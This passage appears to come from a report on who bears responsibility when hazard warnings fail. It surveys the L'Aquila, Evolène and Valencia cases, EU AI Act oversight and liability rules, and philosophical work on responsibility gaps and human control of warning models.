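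In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. According to a news report reposted on Volcano Madness (2015), the appeal judges found the experts' legal duties too vague to use as a test, so they asked whether the experts had followed the science of the time. They concluded that in 2009 the experts had no reason to think the tremors had made a large earthquake more likely. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records that the Court of Cassation upheld the acquittals on 20 November 2015. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

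The fault that remained at the end of the case was in the communication. De Bernardinis had given a reassuring interview just before the meeting. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Cassazione conferma assoluzioni esperti* reports that the prosecutor at the Court of Cassation contrasted the interview with the commission's message, which she did not think had been reassuring enough to calm people's fears.

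Causation was harder to prove than at Evolène, where closing a road would have kept drivers out. A reassuring statement can cause a death only if it changes what someone does. Crispi (2018) describes this as a question of psychological causation, which is whether these people would have gone outside that night if they hadn't heard him. The courts refused some relatives' claims because nobody could prove this link beyond reasonable doubt for their family members.

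The final judgment also distinguished research from public information. Cavallo (2016), a strong critic of the original convictions, quotes its central passages in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*. According to these passages, scientific inquiry must be free, a scientist's social responsibility begins when the work becomes public, and a civil protection body that informs the public must be scientifically correct, clear and unambiguous.

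By that reasoning, the acquittals protect avalanche forecasters less than they may seem to. A forecaster's discussion with colleagues at 3 pm resembles the experts' meeting, but the bulletin is a public communication. However, the Italian ruling doesn't bind Swiss courts, and a carefully worded bulletin is very different from telling people not to worry.

Cavallo also reports that the Italian state, which employed De Bernardinis, was held liable in civil law for failing to supervise him, even though he had been convicted personally.

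### Valencia: an alert after the flood had arrived

On 29 October 2024, floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed more than 220 people. Spain's weather agency had issued its highest warning that morning, and the region's emergency committee met from about 17:00. The regional government's alert reached mobile phones at 20:11, after several towns had already flooded.

In March 2025 an investigating judge in Catarroja named two former regional officials, the minister responsible for emergencies and the senior official under her, as suspects. The judge considered the region responsible for protecting the population and criticised the alert's lateness and wording. Regional leaders blamed national agencies for giving them too little information about the rising water. The alleged faults are therefore in the decision and the communication. There had been no trial by the end of 2025, and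 being a suspect is not a finding of guilt.

### Forecasters and local authorities

| Case | Main fault alleged | Who has been convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Evolène | Decision, with some fault in preparation | Two local officials; final |
| Rigopiano | Preparation, and official conduct by the former prefect | The former prefect and some others, final; three regional officials, in February 2026 |
| L'Aquila | At first the risk analysis, in the end only the communication | One civil protection official; final |
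| Valencia | Decision and communication | Nobody by the end of 2025 |

No one in these cases received a final conviction for issuing too low a danger level. At Evolène, local officials stood trial, but the forecasters who had published level 4 did not. At L'Aquila, the courts ultimately convicted the official who had reassured the public and acquitted the experts who had assessed the risk. Those who were supposed to act on a danger or explain it seem most at risk of being held responsible.

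Forecasts and decisions are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Schweizer and Seiler think the security chief's underlying mistake was to underestimate how far the avalanche could run. That is a forecasting error, though the court treated it as a failure to take measures.

These cases are known because many people died and somebody was prosecuted, so they can't show how often officials are held responsible. In the Evolène case, the investigating judge first declined to open proceedings and opened them only after victims' relatives appealed. There may be many similar warning decisions that no prosecutor examined. None of the four cases involves a false alarm. An unnecessary evacuation may lead to complaints or a claim for lost income, but it rarely causes a death that could lead to a criminal case.

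### What would a model's recommendation change?

No court is known to have ruled on a hazard warning produced by a machine-learning model. The Evolène judgments are the best available guide to how a Swiss court might reason, but they concern people who relied on other people rather than on a model.

If a model recommended level 5, but the forecaster published level 4 and an avalanche reached the road, the recommendation would make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It wouldn't prove negligence, though. Schweizer and Seiler say that even SLF's bulletin isn't binding on a local avalanche service, but that the service needs sound reasons for departing from it. A court could apply the same standard to a forecaster who departs from a model's recommendation.

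A court would also need to know how often the model had been wrong, because the day of the accident alone would show only a correct recommendation and a person who ignored it. If the model had recommended closing a road on 20 days and an avalanche had reached the road on one of them, the forecaster's side could argue that a forecaster might reasonably have stopped heeding it. The other side could use the same record to show that the closures would still have been worthwhile, because one in 20 is 5%, well above the 1% threshold that follows from the illustrative costs used earlier.

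The commune president couldn't avoid responsibility by relying on a guide whose competence nobody disputed, so an official who followed a program's wrong recommendation would probably find it at least as hard to avoid responsibility. The duties to choose, instruct and supervise a subordinate have rough equivalents for a model. The service would have to choose one that had been tested on the hazard in question, use it only within its limits and check its output against other evidence. For example, the Swiss danger-level model can't output level 5, so an official who took a level 4 from it as proof that the danger was no higher would be using it outside its limits.

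How much checking a court would expect is uncertain. The president needed no knowledge of snow to see on a map that a road crossed the red zone, but few officials could spot an error in the simulated weak layer behind a danger level. The ordinary test is what someone with that person's knowledge could have recognised, so a hidden fault in the model might excuse the official but leave open whether anyone else was to blame.

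Without a record, a court may be unable to tell whether the forecaster ignored the model, followed it or never saw it. The security chief at Evolène appears to have left no notes, so nobody could reconstruct why he had chosen level 5. A useful record would include the model's version, inputs and output, the time the forecaster saw the output, and the reason for any override. Time stamps would also reduce hindsight. They would have made it much harder for the experts to use a snowfall total that didn't exist until the next morning.

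Records can help a prosecutor as well as a defendant. Schweizer (2006) says that the court's avalanche expert usually advises on whether the people involved followed best practice. A written reason for an override lets that expert assess the reasoning behind it, even if the decision turned out to be wrong.

### Does fear of prosecution lead to too many warnings?

The risk of a trial could change an official's decision about closing a road. The earlier example weighted a false alarm at 10 and a miss at 1,000, which gave a threshold of about 1%. If the official adds another 1,000 to the weight of a miss for the personal risk of a trial, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. The official would then close the road on some days when the community would be better off with it open.

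Complaints from hotels and employers raise the threshold for warning. If they add 10 to the loss from a false alarm, the threshold returns to about 1%. SLF's forecasters may have published cautious danger levels simply because they thought a miss was much worse than a false alarm, so the caution doesn't prove that they feared blame.

The direct evidence is mostly about people's willingness to do the job. Swissinfo's *Judges stand by verdict over avalanche deaths* reports that the first Evolène verdict caused an outcry among mountain guides and local authorities, who argued that it would discourage people from taking public office. Schweizer and Seiler describe avalanche services asking whether they could still accept the responsibility. Miserez quotes the opposite view, that most guides and safety experts would not be put off. Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*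 reports that after L'Aquila, international bodies worried that scientists might stop advising governments. Losing that advice would be a different problem from excessive warning, and possibly a worse one.

Officials sometimes can't realistically avoid blame by warning everyone. In 2003 a French court convicted the mayor of Chamonix over an avalanche that killed 12 people in the hamlet of Montroc in February 1999. He had told the court that 600 homes in the commune were exposed and that he couldn't evacuate them all, according to AFP's *Mayor of French Alpine resort convicted over lethal avalanche* (2003). Fear of prosecution doesn't help an official in that position work out which homes need to be evacuated first.

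Fear of being held responsible could even make officials less open about danger. The security chief's own level 5 rating counted against him because his measures didn't match it, so another official might decide it is safer not to record a high danger level unless they are ready to evacuate. Schweizer and Seiler instead advise services to document everything, and they think a well-organised service is unlikely to be convicted for an honest misjudgement.

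None of these accounts measures whether the number of warnings changed. Researchers could compare road closures in Valais before and after the 2005 verdict, on days with similar snowfall. Even then, an increase in closures might have another cause, because avalanche services also improved their equipment and procedures after the winter of 1999.

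## What do current rules require of human oversight?

Criminal courts apply general duties of care after a decision has gone wrong. Among the rules that apply beforehand, some determine which organisations may issue official warnings, and newer ones, mostly not yet in force, determine how much control people must have over the software used for those warnings.

### Who may issue an official warning?

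The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, promotes the principle of a "single authoritative voice", which holds that people under threat should hear one official message rather than have to choose between conflicting ones. In a letter, WMO (2024) called it imperative that warnings come from authoritative sources, because so many apps and social media platforms now carry them.

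WMO and the International Telecommunication Union keep a Register of Alerting Authorities. WMO says each country's representative should enter every organisation the country recognises as an alerting authority, so a "single voice" can include more than one organisation. The US entry for the National Weather Service lists the kinds of hazard it covers and the 1890 law that authorises it.

Switzerland divides responsibility by hazard and by type of decision. At the federal level, SLF warns of avalanches, MeteoSwiss of storms, the Federal Office for the Environment of floods and the Swiss Seismological Service of earthquakes. Cantons and communes order closures and evacuations. In the Goms, SLF's bulletin and the commune's notice didn't compete because they served different purposes. A model that recommended closing particular roads would blur the division between issuing warnings and ordering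 closures.

In the United States, many more organisations can reach the public directly. State, county and other agencies apply to the Federal Emergency Management Agency for access to its Integrated Public Alert and Warning System. Once approved, they write their own alerts. The system checks the sender's credentials and passes the message to phones, radio and television, but no federal official reviews each one. Hawaii's false missile alert got through in 2018 because the sender was authorised.

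ShakeAlert's earthquake messages also reach phones through this system, and no person approves them. The rules authorise the agency, but that doesn't settle whether a person has to read each warning first. Under these rules alone, a registered service could publish a model's danger level without anyone reading it, and it would still be an official warning.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the question. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text of the rule on human oversight. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Its provider, usually the developer or supplier, must either build in the means to do this or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight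 must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, interprets Article 14 strictly. It argues that the article prohibits systems with humans "out of the loop" in high-risk uses, and so rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is short.

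The wording of Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output before it takes effect. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers wrote this duty for that use only, which suggests that they didn't mean to require prior approval everywhere. The power to "reverse" an output also makes most sense if the output may already have taken effect.

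The article therefore seems to allow an automatic road closure that officials can check and undo, like the one at Zermatt, but it would rule out a system that nobody could monitor or switch off. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

Stopping a factory robot usually makes it safer, but switching off an avalanche radar leaves the slope unmonitored, so the radar's safe state should keep the barrier it controls down. A siren has no equivalent safe state, so someone would have to tell residents that it is off.

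The requirement on automation bias is weak, since a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still miss errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A warning service could measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. This would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, but Article 14 doesn't set a pass mark.

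### What Article 26 adds

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, stop using it temporarily if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

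A commune that bought an AI-based radar would be the deployer, and the supplier would be the provider. SLF builds and uses its own danger-level model, so it would be both if it were in the EU and the model were high-risk.

The article doesn't specify staffing hours, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes cover at night. Kerr County showed why this matters: a trained official with full authority can't provide oversight while asleep. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A service that wants to be able to explain its decisions should keep its records much longer, because the final judgments on the Evolène avalanche came more than seven years after it.

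### Which warning systems are high-risk?

These duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. A system can qualify if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Two entries in Annex III matter for hazard warnings.

The entry on critical infrastructure, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry on emergency services, which SAPEA quotes, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets their priorities, or triages patients.

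**Software that ranks emergency calls** is the clearest case of a high-risk system, because the annex describes it almost word for word. It would still be high-risk if a dispatcher made the final decision. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk.

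Some Annex III systems qualify for an exception, which Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes as subject to strict conditions. Software that only transcribed what a caller said might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but ranking calls, for example by putting a flooded campsite ahead of a fallen tree, would be hard to describe that way.

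**An automatic road closure** is harder to classify. The first question is whether it uses AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Illgraben alarm combines sensor readings using fixed thresholds, so the Act probably doesn't cover it, even though it turns lights red without human approval. If a neural network decided whether a radar signal was an avalanche, the Act would probably cover the system.

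The Act would then regulate the neural network more strictly than the threshold, even if the threshold gave more false alarms. The Act is a law about AI, which many automated alerts don't use.

An AI system that lowers a barrier to protect drivers looks like a safety component in road traffic. The preamble gives a comparable example, the controls for fire alarms in cloud computing centres. But the entry appears under the heading "critical infrastructure", and a side road to one village may not qualify. The entry also doesn't mention railways, which have their own EU safety legislation. The same radar could therefore be covered by this entry when it protects a road but not when it protects a railway line.

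**A model that drafts an avalanche bulletin** is probably not high-risk. It clearly uses AI, but it proposes a danger level for a region rather than operating a road or dispatching an ambulance. According to SAPEA's review, Annex III doesn't currently include general early-warning tools unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services or involve public benefits and services. However, in an example about floods in Germany, SAPEA assumes that a company supplying predictions for early warning and damage assessment would have to meet the high-risk requirements, without specifying which Annex III entry would apply.

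If the first reading is right, Article 14 wouldn't require human oversight of a fully automated bulletin. A lighter rule in Article 50 might still apply. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it as such, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule would cover a written description of the danger more clearly than a number on a map.

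A system's classification can also change with its use. If a road authority connected a bulletin model to its barriers so that danger level 4 closed the road, the model might become a safety component. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The road authority could therefore become legally responsible for the design of a model it didn't build and might not be able to inspect.

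The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such cases, but they aren't binding. The Commission says the examples in them aren't exhaustive. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

### When the rules apply, and where

The duties for high-risk AI systems have not started yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August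 2030 in any event. The 2030 date matters mainly for systems already in use when the duties begin.

The December date falls near the start of an avalanche season, so a road authority has only the winter of 2026/27 if it wants to test its oversight arrangements in real conditions beforehand.

Switzerland is not in the EU, so the EU AI Act doesn't govern how a Swiss commune closes a road. But the Act applies to foreign providers if they sell their systems in the EU or if the systems' output is used there. A Swiss company that sold an AI-based road alarm to an Austrian province would have to comply. It is much less clear whether an Austrian skier who reads the Swiss bulletin at home is "using" a model's output in the EU.

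Switzerland has no equivalent law yet. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and asked for a draft of the necessary legislation by the end of 2026.

### What would the victim of a missed alarm have to prove?

The AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers, but it doesn't provide compensation for injured people. Compensation is covered by the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

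The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs inside a radar or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and it remains responsible for defects in software updates under its control.

Suppose an AI-based radar in Austria misses an avalanche, the barrier stays up and the snow hits a car. The injured driver would have to prove that the radar was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it.

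A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Missing one avalanche doesn't prove a defect, because a radar that detects 95% of avalanches will miss one in 20 even when it works as designed. The driver would have a stronger case if the avalanche was of a size and type that the manufacturer said the radar could detect, or if the manufacturer had failed to fix a known software fault. To prove causation, she would also have to show that a working barrier would have stopped her in time.

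The directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 14 might help the driver. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

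Human review doesn't protect the manufacturer from such a claim. If a defective radar and a careless official both contributed to the accident, the manufacturer is just as liable to the victim, though it may be able to recover part of the compensation from the official's employer under national law.

A skier hurt after relying on too low a danger level on a website probably could not claim under the directive, because its preamble says that information is not a product. Software that a public service builds for its own non-commercial use is probably outside the directive too. The skier would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

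### What advisers say about human decisions

SAPEA's review goes beyond the law in saying that human approval preserves human authority only if the person can understand and question the AI's advice. It also notes that human-in-the-loop arrangements for the AI tools now used or piloted in crises are not consistently implemented or tested under stress.

SAPEA found no evidence on how much human control each use needs in crisis management. The working group had less than six months and drew partly on other fields, such as medicine. Its advice on oversight is therefore better read as informed judgement than as the result of tests on warning services.

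The review argues that morally difficult decisions and trade-offs should not be left to AI. It also recommends that authorities set their thresholds for action and decide how to weigh different losses before a crisis, and that they apply the same rules whether a model or an expert supplies the forecast. An automatic barrier can meet both recommendations if the commune chooses the threshold in October and the radar only applies it. A village evacuation fits them less well because the trade-off may change overnight, for example if a patient can't be moved.

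SAPEA also recommends explicit criteria for overriding AI, a log of decisions, and rehearsals for escalating problems. Override criteria help with foreseeable faults, such as a missing sensor, but they would have helped less at Blatten, where the threat itself changed. SAPEA considers AI poorly suited to situations without precedent, so a service would also need to let forecasters override a model for reasons the criteria don't cover.

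*Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), a six-page statement by the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, bases its advice on this work. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists the recommendations, which include keeping humans "at the centre of decision-making" and training staff to use non-AI tools as well as AI. Such training would help during a model outage like SLF's. "At the centre of decision-making" is too vague to settle whether a duty forecaster must approve every bulletin.

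The advisers also asked for an inventory of AI tools already in use and a formal assessment of their risks. According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the assessment should compare what AI adds with what other options could do. An avalanche service, for example, could compare a new model with paying for another observer or ten more weather stations.

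Neither the WMO nor the association of European avalanche services appears to have published a rule on when a person must approve an automated warning. The closest example from an avalanche service may be avalanche.report's caution to forecasters about its new dashboard, but that covers only one tool.

*Strengthening equitable, impact-based early warning through artificial intelligence* (Pfeiffer, Dewi and colleagues), an article based on a July 2024 expert meeting, says that warning services need procedures for manually checking the data that AI collects and processes, but that this can be a "monumental challenge". Local offices may not have enough staff to notice false information. One of the article's co-authors is a WMO scientist, but the article is not WMO policy. Any general duty of human review would be hardest to fulfil in places with few trained staff, which may also have the least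 data for building a reliable model.

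## Where should responsibility for oversight sit?

The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible when a competent person misses an avalanche. This is difficult partly because responsibility means several things. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of harm in systems of many AI programs, lists four kinds of responsibility that can be missing when machines learn: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. After a fatal avalanche, these are roughly the blame for the deaths, the explanation owed to the families, the explanation owed to the public, and the duty to prevent such accidents. They can fall on different people. A forecaster may owe a family an explanation without deserving blame, and a service may have to change its procedures even if nobody did anything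 wrong.

### Six candidates and four tests

Four questions help to compare the candidates for oversight. Does the candidate know enough to notice a wrong warning? Can it change the outcome? Does it have time to do so? Can it bear the consequences, for example by compensating victims? A candidate that fails any of the first three doesn't deserve blame, unless the failure was its own fault. The fourth matters mainly for compensation.

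| Candidate | Knows enough? | Can change the outcome? | Has the time? | Can bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty forecaster | Knows the day's snow, but perhaps not the model's weak points | Can change the danger level, but can't close the road | Hours for a bulletin, none for an alarm | Can lose a job, but can't compensate many victims |
| Warning service | Can know the model's record and the staff's workload | Chooses the model, the procedure and the staffing | Months before winter | Usually, as a public body |
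| Local authority | Knows the road and who depends on it | Can close the road or evacuate | Often hours, sometimes minutes | Less easily if it is a small commune |
| Developer or supplier | Knows the design and test results, but not tonight's snow | Can fix faults or warn about limits | Months before winter, little during a storm | Depends on its size and insurance |
| Regulator or auditor | Only what it can inspect | Can demand changes, if it has the power | Before winter or after an accident | Rarely pays for a missed warning |
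| Recipient | May see the slope, but can't inspect the model | Can stay at home | An evening for a skier, seconds for a driver | Suffers the harm, but can't undo it |

The warning service does best overall in the table because it can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened, while one forecaster remembers a few bad days. On a dangerous night, however, only the local authority can close the road, and it may know things that the service in Davos doesn't. An outside auditor can check whether the service's account of its own oversight is true.

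Recipients seem to pass the fourth test only because they are the ones who get hurt, and that doesn't make them responsible for oversight. A driver on an open road at night, for example, cannot assess the snow a thousand metres above it.

### Can a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that a machine can cause harm for which no one is responsible. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. With ordinary machines, the instructions divide this control between maker and user. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is, because exploding isn't part of how a candle normally works.

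A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this division of responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do, and that we can't realistically give them up.

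He also doubts that an expert can close the gap by checking the output. Some machines work too fast for a person to follow, and others use information that their operator lacks. Another problem is that some machines would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every result, as in his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas.

The argument only partly fits avalanche warning. The Illgraben alarm uses fixed thresholds, and SLF trained its danger-level model on past winters before using it. Researchers could therefore run the model for a season and count how often it gave a lower danger level than the bulletin. They couldn't rely on that count if the model changed its own rules every night.

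Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for them. But a warning service can decide whether to use a model without knowing which night it will fail. If tests show that the model misses one dangerous day in 20, whoever approves it accepts that rate. The disagreement is then about whether accepting the rate makes someone answerable for a particular miss. Accepting the rate may not justify blame if the decision was sound, but it is a good reason to make the service compensate the victims and look for improvements. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance.

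Other philosophers, whom *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls "deflationists", think that the gap is less serious and that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. The paper also cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across people and AI systems. This suggests that the public may not insist on finding a single culprit, though it doesn't prove that laypeople are right to assign responsibility this way.

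One view treats even a complex algorithm as a tool whose behaviour reflects the decisions of its designers and users. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes this view alongside proposals to hold AI systems themselves responsible or make them legal persons, which have met much opposition. In avalanche warning, such proposals would achieve little unless someone also funded compensation for victims, and the funder could be held liable directly instead.

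### Blaming the person at the controls

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the nearest person gets the blame for something they barely controlled. Elish compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

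One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the critical cooling water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with filters.

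Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on that aircraft. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a badly designed handover can look like a pilot's failure. A warning service would create the same problem if it considered its software to be working whenever a forecaster had a chance to correct the output.

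Elish doesn't claim blame is always misplaced. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when people can see the operator's mistake but not the design history.

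Her article is about public perceptions of blame in the United States, so it can't show how often courts make this mistake. A convicted operator also isn't always a crumple zone. The security chief at Evolène, for example, recognised the danger and had the influence to get the road closed. The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert fits her description better. He made the error, but his agency had put "This is not a drill" into an exercise message and let one person send an alert to the whole state.

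### Human control from a distance

If putting a person at the controls doesn't guarantee control, something else must provide that guarantee. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that the term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for this control, which they call tracking and tracing.

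Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people behind it, including when circumstances change. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The Swiss danger-level model has a milder version of this weakness because it relies heavily on recent snowfall.

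Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a developer knows that the model underestimates old weak layers but assumes that forecasters will correct for this. The forecasters know they are responsible for the bulletin but think the model handles weak layers well. No one meets both conditions, so the system fails the tracing test even if the developer and forecasters are all careful.

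On this account, human control doesn't require someone to approve each warning. An automatic barrier can be under human control if the commune understands its radar, has chosen the threshold deliberately and accepts responsibility for the result. A forecaster who clicks "approve" without understanding the model doesn't provide control.

The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track, because a hotel owner, an ambulance driver and a road manager may want different thresholds. The theory requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons, but people can disagree about which ones are relevant. Applying the theory can show that nobody understands a system well enough, but people still have to decide between safety and access to a hospital.

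Van den Hoven adds that operators have a duty, before any emergency, to check whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do, much as a pilot checks an aircraft before take-off. Pilots still depend on mechanics and designers, who must make that check possible. The equivalent for a forecaster would be to ask in autumn whether the software shows the model's inputs and whether the shift leaves time to read them.

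### What should the institution have to justify?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) shifts attention to the agency that adopts the system. Green argues that people generally can't provide the protection that oversight rules require of them. The rules can then make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

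His example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they weren't the ones who chose to use a tool with that error rate.

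Green also describes how Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion". SLF's forecasters use the same phrase for their models, more accurately, because each forecaster still drafts an assessment. The phrase would stop being accurate if forecasters only approved the model's proposals.

Green would require institutions to justify both the algorithm and the way people oversee it, rather than assume that human oversight works. If staff must often override a system to make it safe, he says, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. An avalanche service's justification could include the model's record in severe storms and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. It would need more than a statement that a forecaster checks every bulletin.

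Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and laboratory experiments, where people often made decisions worse by overriding algorithms. Avalanche forecasters may do better, because they can receive reports of fresh avalanches that the model lacks. His proposal still applies if they do. If their overrides improve the bulletin, the service can use this to justify having them review the model's output.

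A stronger objection is that an institution can write a justification and then forget it. Snow conditions, staff and software change, so an approval from five years ago is weak evidence that the justification still holds this winter. Someone outside the service would have to recheck the claims periodically and have the power to demand changes.

### One accident under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a model proposes danger level 3 for a valley on a January afternoon. The correct level is 4, but the model uses a snowfall forecast that is 20 centimetres too low. Station measurements on another screen show the error. The duty forecaster has 90 minutes for 60 regions, or 90 seconds each, and accepts the proposal. The bulletin appears at 17:00, and the commune leaves the valley road open. At 23:00 an avalanche kills two people in a car.

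**Approval before release.** The forecaster shouldn't be blamed just because she made the final decision on the danger level. It would be fair to blame her if the software had displayed a clear warning about the snowfall and she had dismissed it unread. But if she had to open another screen for each of 60 regions to find the discrepancy, most of the blame belongs to the service, which designed the task and set the workload.

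The commune can't justify its decision simply by citing the bulletin, because a regional danger level doesn't show that a particular road is safe. If the commune's own snow measurements had passed its limit for closing the road, it knew enough to close it and had the authority and almost six hours to do so. If those measurements also suggested little danger, its mistake is much easier to excuse. The developer shares the blame if it knew that the model made errors on this kind of input and didn't tell the service.

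Under **automatic release with cancellation**, the software publishes level 3 at 17:00 and the forecaster can correct it afterwards. She never chose level 3, so her only possible fault is failing to correct it. If an alert about the snowfall reached her at 19:00, she would have had four hours to raise the level and phone the commune, and ignoring the alert would be a serious failure. But if her shift ended at 18:00 and nobody replaced her, nobody was on duty to use the power to cancel, and the service is to blame.

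Under full automation, no forecaster is involved, and somebody at the service made the main decision months earlier by allowing the model to publish unattended. The questions are whether that person had evidence from similar storms, whether the software checked its snowfall input, and whether the commune knew that nobody reviewed the bulletin. If the bulletin looked the same as when forecasters wrote it, the commune may have relied on a forecaster's review that no longer took place.

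Everyone may also have acted well. The service might have tested the model thoroughly, published its miss rate and told the commune about its limits, and the model might still have missed this storm. Nobody would then deserve blame, but the families would still need compensation and an explanation. Punishing the last person who could have noticed would only hide that the community had accepted some risk.

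Removing the forecaster doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, because people still chose, tested and installed the system. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, make a similar point about automated decisions in general, which people influence by setting the criteria, choosing the training data and tuning the algorithm. Those people are harder to identify years later if nobody recorded who decided what.

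### What the records have to show

*AUDITA* proposes auditing the harmful event rather than the system, because accountability depends on being able to reconstruct what happened. Each design needs different evidence, and in the invented accident, a certificate for the model wouldn't show whether the forecaster saw the snowfall discrepancy.

| Record | Approval before release | Automatic release with cancellation | Full automation |
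|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and inputs | For every proposal | For every release and update | For every release, and for regular checks when there is no alert |
| What the person saw | The screen, including any warnings, and when it opened | When the message arrived and when someone opened it | What the recipients were told about the lack of review |
| Time available | Minutes until the deadline and number of regions to check | Time left in which a correction could still help | Time from detection to the hazard's arrival |
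| Reason for the decision | Reason for any override, and for accepting a flagged proposal | Reason for cancelling, or for leaving a questioned release in place | Reasons for the threshold and for running without review, with the name of whoever approved them |

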